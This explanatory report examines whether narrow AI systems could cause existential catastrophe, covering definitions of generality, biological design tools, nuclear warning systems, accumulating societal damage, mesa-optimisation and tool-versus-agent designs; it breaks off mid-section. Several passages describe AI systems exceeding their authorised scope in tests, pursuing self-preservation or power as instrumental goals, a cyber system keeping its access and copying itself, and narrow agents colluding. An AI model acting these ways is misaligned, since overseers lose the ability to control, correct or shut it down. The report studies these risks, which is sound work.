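# Can narrow AI systems pose existential risk, and what probability of misalignment is acceptable?

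## What do narrow, general, agentic and existential mean here?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems cause human extinction or do damage from which humanity never recovers. Most writers on this risk have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that would match people across nearly every kind of mental work, or even stronger systems. But many AI systems do only one job, such as playing chess, recognising speech or picking the next post in a feed. Kasirzadeh notes in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) that some authors, including the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, have suggested that extreme ability in a narrow field might be dangerous enough to pose an existential risk. This report asks whether a system that nobody built as a general intelligence could cause a catastrophe of that size. It also asks how small the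 chance should be that an AI system departs from its makers' intentions with catastrophic results before anyone builds or releases it.

People disagree about both questions partly because they use the main words differently. Deep Blue and AlphaFold are at the narrow end of the scale. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, only played chess. AlphaFold predicts the shape into which a protein folds from its sequence of amino acids. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from AlphaFold's maker, Google DeepMind, rates it above the most capable scientists at that task. GPT-6 Astra, new in September 2026, is towards the general end. It is a general language model that also works as an agent: OpenAI presents it as a system users can delegate tasks to, and it can operate a computer. A coding model, which writes and repairs software,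 is harder to place. It usually starts as a language model, a network that has learned to predict text by training on an enormous body of writing.

### Three ways to draw the line

"Narrow" and "general" usually refer to how many tasks a system can do. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), describes narrow AI as AI trained for a particular task or small set of tasks, which needs retraining for new ones. General-purpose AI can do a wide range of tasks, including many it wasn't explicitly trained for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly defines it by the "wide variety of tasks" it can do. Morris and colleagues rated breadth and quality separately in a table that *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces. In that table, AlphaFold and Stockfish, a modern chess engine, are superhuman but narrow,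 while the ChatGPT of 2023 is "emerging" AGI, meaning that it is broad but only about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better.

Classifying systems as either narrow or general is too coarse. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to this split in Morris's scheme, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts, and their own *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) grades generality in five steps, from agents for one specialised task to a system that could do the whole range of human cognitive work.

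*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that counting the tasks a system can do measures the wrong thing, because developers can raise its skill at each task by adding training data. Chollet's simplest example is a lookup table that stores a vast number of video game situations, each with a good move, and responds to a new situation with the move for the nearest stored one. With enough data, such a table could play any game well, but it would learn nothing that carries over to anything else. He also cites OpenAI Five, which practised the video game Dota 2 for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top human players. It handled only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of OpenAI opening it to the public, players well below champion level found reliable ways to beat it.

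Chollet wants to measure how efficiently a system acquires skill. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get similar practice on tasks they weren't told about in advance, the more intelligent one ends up with more skill. He ranks systems by how broadly they generalise. A program that plays noughts and crosses by working through every position does not generalise at all. An image classifier that can tell cats from dogs in new images generalises locally. A car that could drive itself anywhere, or a robot that could make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, would generalise broadly, and people generalise further still. Even people are general only within limits. For example, they are good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points but surprisingly bad at finding the longest.

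A third approach looks at who does the adapting. Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, an independently published monograph, calls a system narrow if, whenever its circumstances change in a way that matters, a human being has to make the adjustment from outside. Goertzel had written something similar in *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023): change the context of a narrow system a little, and people typically have to reprogram or reconfigure it. Kriuk follows the idea to an uncomfortable place. Foundation models, the large multi-purpose models behind today's chatbots, are on his account mostly narrow, since people write the prompts, choose the extra training and build the surrounding software. He offers a rough index of the opposite quality, adaptivity:

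(1 − h / h_max) × ρ

Here h is the number of settings people must choose for each new task, h_max is the number for a system that experts tuned by hand, and ρ is the system's performance divided by the hand-tuned system's. A system with 5 settings and 95% of the performance of a hand-tuned system with 50 would get 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86. Kriuk admits that the index is crude and that developers could game it by hiding their choices in defaults.

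The three approaches can classify the same model differently. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, as it stood in July 2026, was clearly general by breadth. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits it with solving a long-open mathematical problem, the cycle double cover conjecture, and with beating the game Pokémon FireRed. But Sol did poorly at picking up new skills, scoring 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard set-up, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. ARC-AGI-3, a descendant of a test that Chollet devised, puts a system into unfamiliar games without instructions and leaves it to infer the rules and the goal, as Buntz explains in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (2026). OpenAI's staff then tripled Sol's score by changing two settings in the harness,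 the software around the model, so that Sol kept its earlier reasoning and condensed long histories. By Kriuk's definition, this makes Sol narrow, because people made the adjustment.

By September the verdict on skill acquisition had shifted. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in one that preserves the model's reasoning between requests, and that it used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. This is hard to reconcile with the view that language models are big lookup tables. It doesn't quite settle the question under Chollet's definition, which also discounts skill that comes from prior experience, because a test score does not reveal how much practice on similar games went into training. The results change Kriuk's verdict less. TNW points out that Astra still scored 96.7% with reasoning effort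 at zero in OpenAI's preferred harness, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the standard one. Human engineering around the model mattered more than how long the model reasoned. Still, the model worked out the rules of each game unaided, which earns partial credit on Kriuk's account.

Breadth is the most useful of the three for a question about catastrophe. If nearly all of today's AI counts as narrow, "can narrow AI be dangerous?" becomes "can today's AI be dangerous?", and Deep Blue and Astra fall into the same category. Human control doesn't make a system safe either, because the person in control may be careless or hostile. So narrow AI here means a system that is competent in one task or a small family of tasks and needs retraining to do others. General AI means a system that is competent across most cognitive tasks, including many that nobody specifically trained it for. Most real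 systems fall between the two.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre separates breadth from two other properties that affect how dangerous a system is, autonomy (independence of action) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He reads AGI as "autonomous general intelligence" and argues that the risks are most acute when all three are high. The bidding bot, the small language model, AlphaGo (a program that plays the board game Go) and the self-driving car are his examples; the other placements apply his scheme.

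| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction bidding bot | High | Low | Low |
| Small language model | Low | High | Low |
| AlphaGo | Low | Low | High |
| Self-driving car | High | Low | High, at driving |
| Chess engine | Low | Low | High |
| AlphaFold | Low | Low | High |
| Coding model that only suggests code | Low | Medium to high | High, at programming |
| GPT-6 Astra working as an agent | Medium to high | High | High |

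The car is hard to classify because driving is nominally one task, but Aguirre concedes that doing it reliably takes extensive knowledge of the real world. Chollet puts a fully self-driving car one level above ordinary machine learning for the same reason. The coding model is also hard to classify, because software that lets it run its own code, read the result and try again makes it more autonomous without changing the model itself. Aguirre warns that developers who push hard on one of the three properties tend to raise the others, and he doubts that anyone can easily make a very general and capable system that resists being turned into an autonomous one.

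### Agency, misalignment and catastrophe

Agency means choosing sequences of actions because of their expected outcomes. AlphaFold has none, since it only outputs a structure. A chess engine has a limited form, since it searches for lines of play that lead to a win, but it considers only moves on the board. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent more strictly, as a system that plans towards goals, adapts over several uncertain steps and acts on its surroundings, for instance by creating files or using the web, with little or no human oversight. Astra is the clearest candidate when it works on a delegated task.

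Agency is easily confused with autonomy, which itself has two meanings. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) quotes Russell and Norvig, who say that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of its own perception and learning. A bidding bot that follows its programmer's rules all night with nobody watching has hardly any autonomy by this definition, but it has plenty in Aguirre's sense, which is the one that matters for oversight.

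A system is misaligned when it pursues goals, or behaves in ways, that its developers and users did not intend. The definition covers behaviour as well as goals because behaviour is what people can observe. OpenAI tested whether models go beyond their authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards of the released product, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, and Astra did so in none of the cases. These are OpenAI's figures for its own products, and a zero rate in one test does not show that the rate would be zero in other situations. Aguirre would add that behaving well in tests does not prove a system has the values its makers wanted. Misuse is a separate problem, in which the system does what its user wants and the user wants to cause harm.

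An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh uses a similar definition from the philosopher Toby Ord, and Nick Bostrom's 2013 definition covers all intelligent life that originates on Earth. A global catastrophe kills or harms people on a very large scale, but humanity can recover from it. A plague that killed a billion people would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors rebuilt. Evidence that an AI system could help cause such a plague is therefore not by itself evidence that it could cause an existential catastrophe, although nobody can be confident in advance about what a badly damaged civilisation would survive. Ord thinks of an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event, while Kasirzadeh argues that smaller harms could gradually accumulate until an ordinary shock causes an irreversible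 collapse.

"Risk" also has several meanings. Kasirzadeh finds it used for an unwanted event, the cause of that event, the event's probability, and that probability multiplied by the size of the loss. A limit on acceptable misalignment is a risk threshold, which uses the probability sense because it sets a maximum chance for a harm of a given severity.

### Small models and narrow jobs

A small model can be general, though people often assume it is narrow. Size refers to the number of parameters a model has (the adjustable numbers, also called weights, that training sets) or the amount of computation that went into it. AlphaFold and OpenAI Five are both narrow, but AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation behind GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship of 2023, by Aguirre's figure, while OpenAI Five had 45,000 years of practice. A language model that fits on a laptop may be weak at translation,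 arithmetic, programming and recipes, but it is still a general system because predicting text draws on many different abilities.

The other difficult case is a general model used for a narrow job. Suppose a power company sets up a language model to answer questions about bills, with a filter that blocks everything else. The *Singapore Consensus* distinguishes an AI model from an AI system, which combines one or more models with parts such as interfaces and filters. In this example, the system has one function, but the model inside it can still write code and discuss chemistry. If the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its parameters and run it, somebody can run it without the filter. Aguirre advises assuming that people will remove whatever guardrails they can from widely available models.

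The coding model was hard to place because further training on one subject does not clearly make a general model narrow. Aguirre imagines developers spending half of a computing budget on general training and half on a narrow range of tasks, which would produce a system with superhuman skill in its speciality and near-human general ability. A practical way to check how narrow a system is would be to give it a different task without retraining it. A coding model will usually draft a letter if asked, whereas a chess engine cannot even receive the request.

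The distinction between narrow and general systems affects how much an experiment can prove. If researchers train a language model a little further on one narrow task and it behaves differently in unrelated conversations, they have learned something about general models, which can hold conversations outside that task. If a small language model copies itself to another computer, that is a finding about weak general systems. Neither result would apply to a narrow system like AlphaFold without a separate argument.

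The distinction between narrow and general systems also determines who has to meet a limit on risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers only general-purpose AI. Aguirre wants the strictest legal liability for systems that are high on all three of his properties, and lighter treatment for those that are weak, narrow or passive. That division is sensible if narrow systems cannot do the worst kind of damage, but Aguirre adds in a footnote that an expert virology system, "even if narrow and passive", should probably face more scrutiny. If he is right, a maximum probability of catastrophe that applies only to general systems would miss some of the dangerous ones. If it applies to every system, even chess engine developers would have to prove their products harmless. Anyone who proposes a limit therefore has to say which systems must meet it, and that depends on what narrow systems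 can do.

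## Can a narrow system without goals cause an existential catastrophe?

AlphaFold only predicts protein shapes, so it can't decide to hurt anyone. A system like that could contribute to an existential catastrophe only if people used its output in harmful ways, or if an institution relied on it so heavily that it acted on the system's mistakes. Most of the argument is therefore about how people and institutions use such systems.

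Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, a chapter that first appeared in 2018, break existential risk into three parts:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The hazard is the outside source of danger. Vulnerability is a weakness in human systems that makes people more likely to be harmed by the hazard, and exposure is the contact between hazard and vulnerability. Earthquakes, for example, put a town at risk only if it lies in an earthquake zone and its buildings or institutions would fail in a quake. Nobody has units for these quantities, so the formula can't produce a number. But it helps explain how a narrow AI system could add to the risk without killing people directly, since it could make society more fragile or make an existing weapon easier to get. Liu and colleagues allow that a few hazards, such as a physics experiment that made this part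 of space uninhabitable, would be so large that vulnerability and exposure would hardly matter.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, similarly argue that existing AI is already a risk factor. They take the term from Ord, and it means a situation that makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or leaves humanity less able to respond to one, without itself being such a catastrophe. The usual example is a war between great powers, which could push the countries involved to build or use worse weapons. But the paper deliberately leaves out most of AI's benefits, so it can't show that narrow AI raises existential risk on balance. Liu and colleagues point out that the same surveillance tools could help the police stop someone from engineering a pandemic and help a dictator find his opponents.

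### A biological design tool in the wrong hands

Suppose a small group wants to start a pandemic. A biological design tool, a model trained on genetic sequences or protein structures, proposes designs to fit whatever specification the group gives it. The group then has to obtain the DNA, turn it into a working virus in a laboratory and release it, and health authorities have to fail to contain the outbreak. The tool does only the design step, and it would do the same for a vaccine researcher. Researchers have already done something similar with chemicals, though only on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), a review of the field, recounts how they redirected a drug-discovery model toward toxic molecules and within hours had a list of tens of thousands of candidates, some of them new.

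In the most striking recent result on viruses, researchers used Evo and Evo 2, two models trained on DNA, to generate complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the resulting phages were viable. This is an advance on designing single proteins, but the researchers worked from a small, known phage, and a later study by Black and colleagues found viable designs only close to known sequences. Phages don't infect people, and an unfamiliar sequence isn't necessarily dangerous. To cause a pandemic, a virus would also have to spread well between people and make them seriously ill. Chan and colleagues report that nobody has published a case of AI designing a new human pathogen that then worked in the laboratory, but this is only modest reassurance, because anyone who had done so for a weapon would keep it secret.

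Biological AI tools have few safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that 23% of the best-performing tools have high potential for misuse, that 61.5% of those are fully open-source, and that only 3% of 375 surveyed tools have any safeguards. Chan and colleagues give the same 61.5% for a survey that examined 57 leading tools in detail. If the figures come from the same survey, the 61.5% represents only 8 of 13 tools, but a group intent on misuse needs only one good tool. Excluding dangerous material from the training data offers limited protection. Evo 2's developers excluded viruses known to infect humans, but other researchers later got around this with further training, although the resulting ability was modest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that protections for specialised biological and chemical tools tend to lag behind those for general-purpose systems.

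A better place to stop an attack is where a digital design becomes a physical molecule. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether an order resembles a known dangerous sequence. Narrow AI design tools weaken this check because they can produce sequences that look different but do a similar job. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) cites Wittmann and colleagues (2025) as evidence that screening has needed strengthening to keep pace with AI-redesigned variants. Defenders have responded by improving it.

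Laboratory work is another barrier, and researchers disagree about how strong it is. Chan and colleagues describe a randomised study of 153 people in which access to language models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks related to work with viruses. In another study, of biological tasks done entirely on a computer, novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Both studies tested general models, so they are only indirect evidence about narrow tools, but they suggest that AI helps much more with information and analysis than with handling equipment. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments give too much weight to tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and rarely write down. If they are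 right, the laboratory step is easier than the randomised study suggests.

A narrow tool can also become more dangerous without changing, if other software makes it easier to use. Specialised software usually takes expertise to run, which keeps most people from misusing it. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, says that agents built on language models can already do some of the initial work of choosing and operating such tools. An evaluation of the tool alone would miss this added risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that evaluations in general mostly assess one tool at a time, and that it is unclear whether they overestimate or underestimate the risk from several systems working together.

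The evidence supports only the claim that design tools could raise the chance of an engineered pandemic, mainly by helping people who already have skills, equipment and a motive. Such a pandemic could easily be a global catastrophe.

### Warning systems in nuclear command

A nuclear catastrophe can happen without anyone wanting it. A system that sorts satellite and radar signals into missile launches and everything else could label something harmless as an attack. Officers would pass the warning up the chain of command, and the country's leader would have minutes to decide what to do. Under a policy called launch on warning, the country might fire before the supposed missiles arrived. The other side would see real missiles coming and fire back. The software would only have mislabeled a signal, and people following their plans would have launched the missiles.

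Something close to this happened in 1983, without modern AI, when Soviet warning computers reported American missile launches that had not taken place. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that it was a false alarm. A good AI system might produce fewer false alarms than the older computers, but officers might trust it too much, or commanders might cut the time and staff available for checking it. Its reliability would also be hard to measure, because no country has recordings of a real nuclear attack to test it on. Narrow systems can also go badly wrong when someone tampers with their training data. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen mention a study of a system for recommending drug doses, in which 8% faulty training data changed the dose by more than 75% for half of the patients. An enemy would find it much harder to reach a military's data than a researcher does to alter data in an experiment,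 but the study shows that a small amount of faulty data can cause large errors.

The United States combines fallible warning systems, centralised launch authority and launch on warning. Liu and colleagues classify this combination as an intended vulnerability, because the government knowingly accepts some danger of accidental war to keep its forces ready. They quote the theorist Kenneth Boulding, who argued that nuclear weapons with no chance of going off would not deter anybody. If he is right, better software can lower the risk of an accident, but governments won't want to eliminate it.

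AI could also make nuclear war more likely even when it works as intended and humans still decide whether to launch. Deterrence depends on each side believing that it could strike back after a surprise attack, which requires weapons the enemy can't find. Liu and colleagues worry that AI systems that analyse large amounts of sensor data could make these hidden weapons vulnerable. If one country's program became very good at locating submarines, for instance, a rival might fear losing its submarines and fire early in a crisis. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen add that an AI arms race between nuclear states, or cyberattacks on each other's secrets, could raise the chance of a first strike.

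### Damage that accumulates

Even a recommender system, which picks the next post in a feed, could add to existential risk, according to Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen. In their scenario, a company sets the system to maximise the time people spend on its site, and the system learns to show more of the posts that make people angry because those hold their attention. Users become more polarised and more exposed to false information, politicians become less willing to compromise, and fewer people trust the authorities. If a pandemic then arrives, a government that can't pass laws has to persuade a public that doesn't believe it to isolate and get vaccinated. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen point to the misinformation that spread on social media during COVID-19.

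Kasirzadeh bases her accumulative view of existential risk on sequences like this one. She contrasts it with the decisive view, in which one superintelligent system causes an abrupt disaster. In the accumulative view, several AI systems each do local damage, which spreads through connected parts of society and compounds. Society slowly loses its ability to correct problems before the final shock.

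She illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040. By then, fabricated media have ruined public debate, household devices are full of security holes, surveillance is everywhere, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Attackers then use AI to bring down power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash financial markets that were already unstable, and riots follow. People who no longer trust official information don't cooperate with efforts to restore order. Hospitals and communications fail, governments are too busy at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

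The scenario is limited as evidence about narrow systems because several of her 2040 systems look much more general. Recommenders, face recognition and trading algorithms are narrow, but the scenario also includes personal assistants that act for their users and AI that handles its own maintenance and creative development. It is hard to see how 40% of jobs could disappear without systems of that kind. If only the narrow systems remained, institutions might still decay, but the economic shock would probably be a lot smaller.

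Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or failing to recover. She replies that today's world is far more connected than any earlier one, and cites COVID-19 as a local crisis that quickly became global. This answers only part of the objection, because societies got through COVID-19, and connectedness doesn't explain why the survivors of a collapse could not rebuild over centuries. She acknowledges that much work remains, and wants simulations and monitoring to find the dangerous thresholds. For now, the accumulative view describes a plausible mechanism, but nobody can say how probable it is.

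Some slow damage could be existential without causing a collapse. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that AI surveillance raises the chance of a repressive regime that is both global and lasting, which would count as an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition even if everyone survived. The software could be entirely narrow. A system that matches faces to names has no political aims, but rulers could use it to pursue theirs. Making such a regime permanent would be difficult, because it would have to control the whole world and survive every succession, revolt and economic crisis from then on.

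### From mass death to extinction

A team at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, studied the gap between killing a huge number of people and killing everyone. Its leader, Michael Vermeer, described the work in 2025 in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. It asked only whether an AI could kill everyone using nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate change, not whether it would want to.

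Vermeer's team concluded that nuclear weapons would most likely not cause human extinction, even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. They reasoned that people are too numerous and spread out for the blasts to reach them all, that the fires would put up less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and that there aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the farmland. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen are more pessimistic, and follow Ord in treating extinction through nuclear winter and famine as possible. Vermeer's team doesn't rule that out, since it says only "most likely".

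Pathogens worried the team more. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave over 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could be enough to revive the species. Reducing eight billion people to 4,000 would mean killing all but one in every two million. The team judged that engineered pathogens could probably come close to total lethality, but that isolated communities would survive unless someone reached them too. Warming from carbon dioxide would leave people somewhere to live, even if only near the poles. Making the whole planet uninhabitable would take a few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases, which someone would have to produce while evading international monitoring.

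Vermeer says none of these scenarios could happen by accident. He lists four things an AI would need and argues that the attempt would fail if any one were missing. The table applies his list to the three routes above and shows who would have to supply each thing if the AI itself had no goals.

| Requirement | Biological design tool | Nuclear warning system | Accumulating damage |
|---|---|---|---|
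| An aim of causing extinction | The attackers | Nobody | Nobody |
| Control of the physical means | The attackers, through a laboratory and a way to spread the disease | The armed forces, which already have the weapons | Nobody in particular |
| Human help, and secrecy for long enough | The attackers | Nobody; the launch needs no plot | Nobody |
| Ability to carry on after society collapses | The attackers, if they outlive their own plague | Nobody | Nobody |

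A narrow system without goals has none of the four abilities by itself, and the last is the hardest for people to supply for it. Terrorists who wanted everyone dead would have to keep hunting survivors as they lost their own suppliers, transport and colleagues. This makes extinction through a goalless tool very unlikely. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four abilities, perhaps even unintentionally, but that AI would have goals of its own.

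Vermeer considers the three threats only one at a time, whereas Kasirzadeh, and Liu and colleagues, are mainly worried about disasters that strike a society already weakened by earlier ones. More importantly, the RAND team counted only "a complete wipeout of our species". Extinction is only one kind of existential catastrophe, and 800,000 scattered survivors might keep the species going without ever rebuilding science, industry or anything like modern life. RAND's calculations don't cover that outcome, which is how narrow AI is most likely to contribute to an existential catastrophe.

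The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* criticises the study for being sceptical despite the warnings of many top AI researchers, and for making recommendations that discourage a precautionary pause. The appeal to experts isn't a strong reply to a calculation about warheads and survivors. The criticism of the recommendations is stronger, because the difficulty of causing extinction doesn't show that precaution is a mistake. Vermeer argues against a pause on separate grounds, that people care a great deal about AI's benefits.

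### Are these AI risks or human risks?

Someone could accept all of this and still say that it has little to do with AI. The terrorists are responsible for the plague, the generals for the launch policy, and the company for its feed. On this view, AI is an instrument, like a microscope or a radar set, and people don't usually attribute existential risk to instruments.

This is mostly right about blame, but blame is a poor guide to probability. If a pandemic is more likely when anyone can download a certain design tool, then the tool adds to the risk, whoever is at fault. The same test would apply to microscopes, which presumably help doctors far more than they help terrorists. FAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), a briefing book for American policymakers, similarly treats AI as something that makes existing dangers worse, including the possible spread of biological and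 nuclear weapons.

The label does affect what people do about the risk. If the problem is human misuse, useful measures include checks on DNA orders, limits on who can get the most dangerous tools, and more time for leaders to decide before a launch. Research into giving AI systems the right goals would not help with a tool that has no goals. The label also affects who has to act, because a DNA supplier or a defence ministry may be able to prevent more harm than the software's developer can. A further question is whether the law covers developers of specialised biological tools.

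It also matters for any limit on misalignment. The false alarm in the nuclear example counts as misaligned behaviour because nobody intended it. The submarine finder and the terrorists' design tool do exactly what their users want, so neither is misaligned. The design tool's developer could show that the chance of misalignment was practically zero and still have made a pandemic more likely.

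## Can a system built for one task come to pursue goals of its own?

According to Vermeer, an AI could wipe out humanity only if it had that goal, and a protein model or a radar classifier has no goals. A system with one task could come to have goals in two ways. Training could produce a program that pursues something its developers never chose, or people could take a system that only gives answers and set it up to act on them.

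### Goals that arise in training

People train a neural network by choosing a score, such as the share of games won, and running a learning algorithm that adjusts the network's parameters to raise it. They don't write the network's inner workings themselves. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) point out in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that the resulting network may just apply rules of thumb that score well, or it may run its own search, comparing possible actions and picking the one that does best by some internal measure. They call a network that runs such a search a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word for "below", because it sits below the learning algorithm, which is also an optimiser.

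"Risks from Learned Optimization" attributes a goal to a network only if the network searches for ways to achieve it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but the cap's designer did the searching, not the cap. Most image classifiers don't search either, so they don't have goals in this sense.

A searching network can easily end up with the wrong goal, because the learning algorithm responds only to what the network does during training. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, developers reward an agent for reaching the door of a maze, and every door in training happens to be red. "Go to the door" and "go to the red thing" earn the same reward, so training can't distinguish between them. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent might still navigate expertly, but to a red object instead of a door.

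That maze is hypothetical, but Langosco and colleagues found something similar in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. The agent was a narrow system, but the result doesn't show whether it was searching internally or following a habit.

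Hubinger and colleagues use a small model to explain when training would favour a network that searches. The learning algorithm settles on the amount of search, x, that maximises

(P − f(x)) / N + x

P is the total amount of selection that training can do, measured in bits, where each bit halves the number of candidate strategies. N is the number of different situations the network must handle, and f(x) is the part of P needed to produce a network capable of x bits of search. The remaining P − f(x) bits must be divided among all N situations, but the network can apply all x bits of search to each situation it encounters.

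Suppose each bit of search uses up 100 bits of training. If the training is spread over 10 situations, each situation loses 10 bits of preparation and gains only one bit of search, so habits work better. With 1,000 situations, each loses only a tenth of a bit for the same gain, which makes search the better option.

A narrow task may offer some protection, and Hubinger and colleagues propose restricted training tasks as a way to make mesa-optimisers less likely. But one task can contain a huge number of situations. Simple rules are enough for noughts and crosses, whereas chess has so many positions that a network without a built-in search would plausibly have to learn to search to play well. Even a network trained on a single long maze might learn to solve mazes in general, since a general method can take less space to store than a list of turns. Hubinger and colleagues also expect search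 to be more likely when a network can store information between steps, or when its task involves predicting people, who are optimisers themselves.

All of this shows that a narrow system could have a goal, even one nobody wanted, but it gives little evidence of how often that happens. In the model, every situation needs a completely separate strategy, which is rarely true in reality. Hubinger and colleagues call the model a toy, and they also admit that "optimiser" has no precise general definition, which makes it hard to check whether a given network is one. An agent that chases red objects is a faulty product that its owner can turn off. A system that would try to prevent its owner from turning it off is a more serious worry.

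### Why a chess engine does not resist being switched off

An instrumental goal is one a system pursues because it helps achieve another goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Bostrom and Steve Omohundro for the claim that self-preservation and power-seeking are likely to emerge whatever goal an AI starts with. A system can't achieve much once it's switched off, so almost any goal gives it a reason to stay on.

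Chess engines seem to be a counterexample to the idea that capable, goal-directed systems will resist being switched off. Bengio and colleagues count a chess engine as goal-directed because it favours winning over losing, and it plans better than any human player. It can't win a game after someone switches it off, yet no chess engine has tried to stop anyone from doing so.

A chess engine searches only through moves on the board. Its model of the world doesn't include an operator, a computer or a power cable. Pulling the plug isn't a move, so the engine never compares a future in which it is running with one in which it isn't. Improving its chess wouldn't change this, because a deeper search would still cover only chess positions.

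To plan for its own preservation, a system would need a model that includes the machine it runs on and the people who can stop or alter it. It would also have to represent itself as the program on that machine, predict that stopping the program would leave its goal unmet, and have some action available that could affect the outcome. Bengio and colleagues make a similar point with three "pillars" of agency: intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions open to a system). They claim that loss of human control requires all three, and that taking away any one would therefore remove most of the danger.

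Knowledge of people and computers doesn't by itself give a system goals of its own. Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that a system can know a great deal about the world and still stick safely to its task, using machine translation as his example. A translation model may have been trained on thousands of pages about engineers shutting down servers, but it still produces the most likely translation of a sentence and doesn't choose words for their effect on its own future.

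Something like self-preservation could also arise without understanding. If a system loses points when it is interrupted during training, and some action happens to prevent interruptions, the learning algorithm will strengthen that action as it would any other that raises the score. Drexler calls tendencies like this tropisms, a word biologists use for a plant's growth towards light, and denies that they amount to a will. Such a tendency could still be a nuisance to operators, but it probably wouldn't prevent a kind of shutdown that never came up in training.

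The table gives a rough judgement of how much of the relevant knowledge four narrow systems would have if developers built each one only for its task, without a general language model inside.

| System | Knowledge of computers | Knowledge of people who could stop it | Knowledge of itself as a program | Actions that could keep it running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | None | None | None | None |
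| Trading system | Exchange connections and delays | Little beyond loss limits | Its holdings, but not its software | Staying within its loss limits |
| Laboratory system | Its own instruments | Little beyond schedules | Little or none | Few |
| Cyber system | Extensive | Administrators and other defenders | Possibly none, but within easy reach | Many |

The trading system might learn that heavy losses end its session and trade more cautiously, as its owners want. The greater danger is that it works too fast for its operators to stop it, even if it never resists them. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern mentions Knight Capital, an American trading firm that suffered a disaster of this kind. High-frequency trading firms can't have many humans in the decision process, so losses can mount before anyone understands what has gone wrong.

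A laboratory system that runs a drug-discovery robot would have knowledge of compounds and instruments. It could produce something dangerous, but that danger would come from the chemistry and wouldn't depend on the system having a goal of staying on. Bengio and colleagues suggest limiting such systems to actions within their speciality, so that the robot could mix reagents and do nothing else.

The cyber system is more worrying than the chess engine, which learns only about chess. The cyber system deals with computers, running programs, passwords, logs, and the administrators who lock intruders out. A program that is good at keeping its access to a network while defenders try to remove it already has most of what it needs to protect itself, and some of its actions could even copy it to new machines. It would only have to learn that one of the programs in its model is itself. Training would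 not necessarily teach it this, and a program that looked only for errors in source code might never learn it.

Bengio and colleagues similarly think that people might be able to operate narrow agents safely if the agents' abilities are limited enough. But they think the agents' agency would still pose some risk, and that several narrow systems could collude.

### Turning tools into agents

Developers might avoid these problems by building systems that only advise. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known case for this in 2012, in a critique of the Singularity Institute, an AI risk research group that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His main example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes on things like distance and traffic and displays the best one. The driver can change the settings or ignore the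 route, and the software has no goal that tricking her would serve.

Karnofsky described both tools and agents as programs that first calculate which action would most increase some quantity, given the available data. A tool then explains the result to a person, including the likely side effects and the alternatives, while an agent carries out the action. In almost all software he knew of, programmers could separate the calculation from the execution. He therefore expected that even AGI could run as a tool, which would be extremely useful and far safer than an agent.

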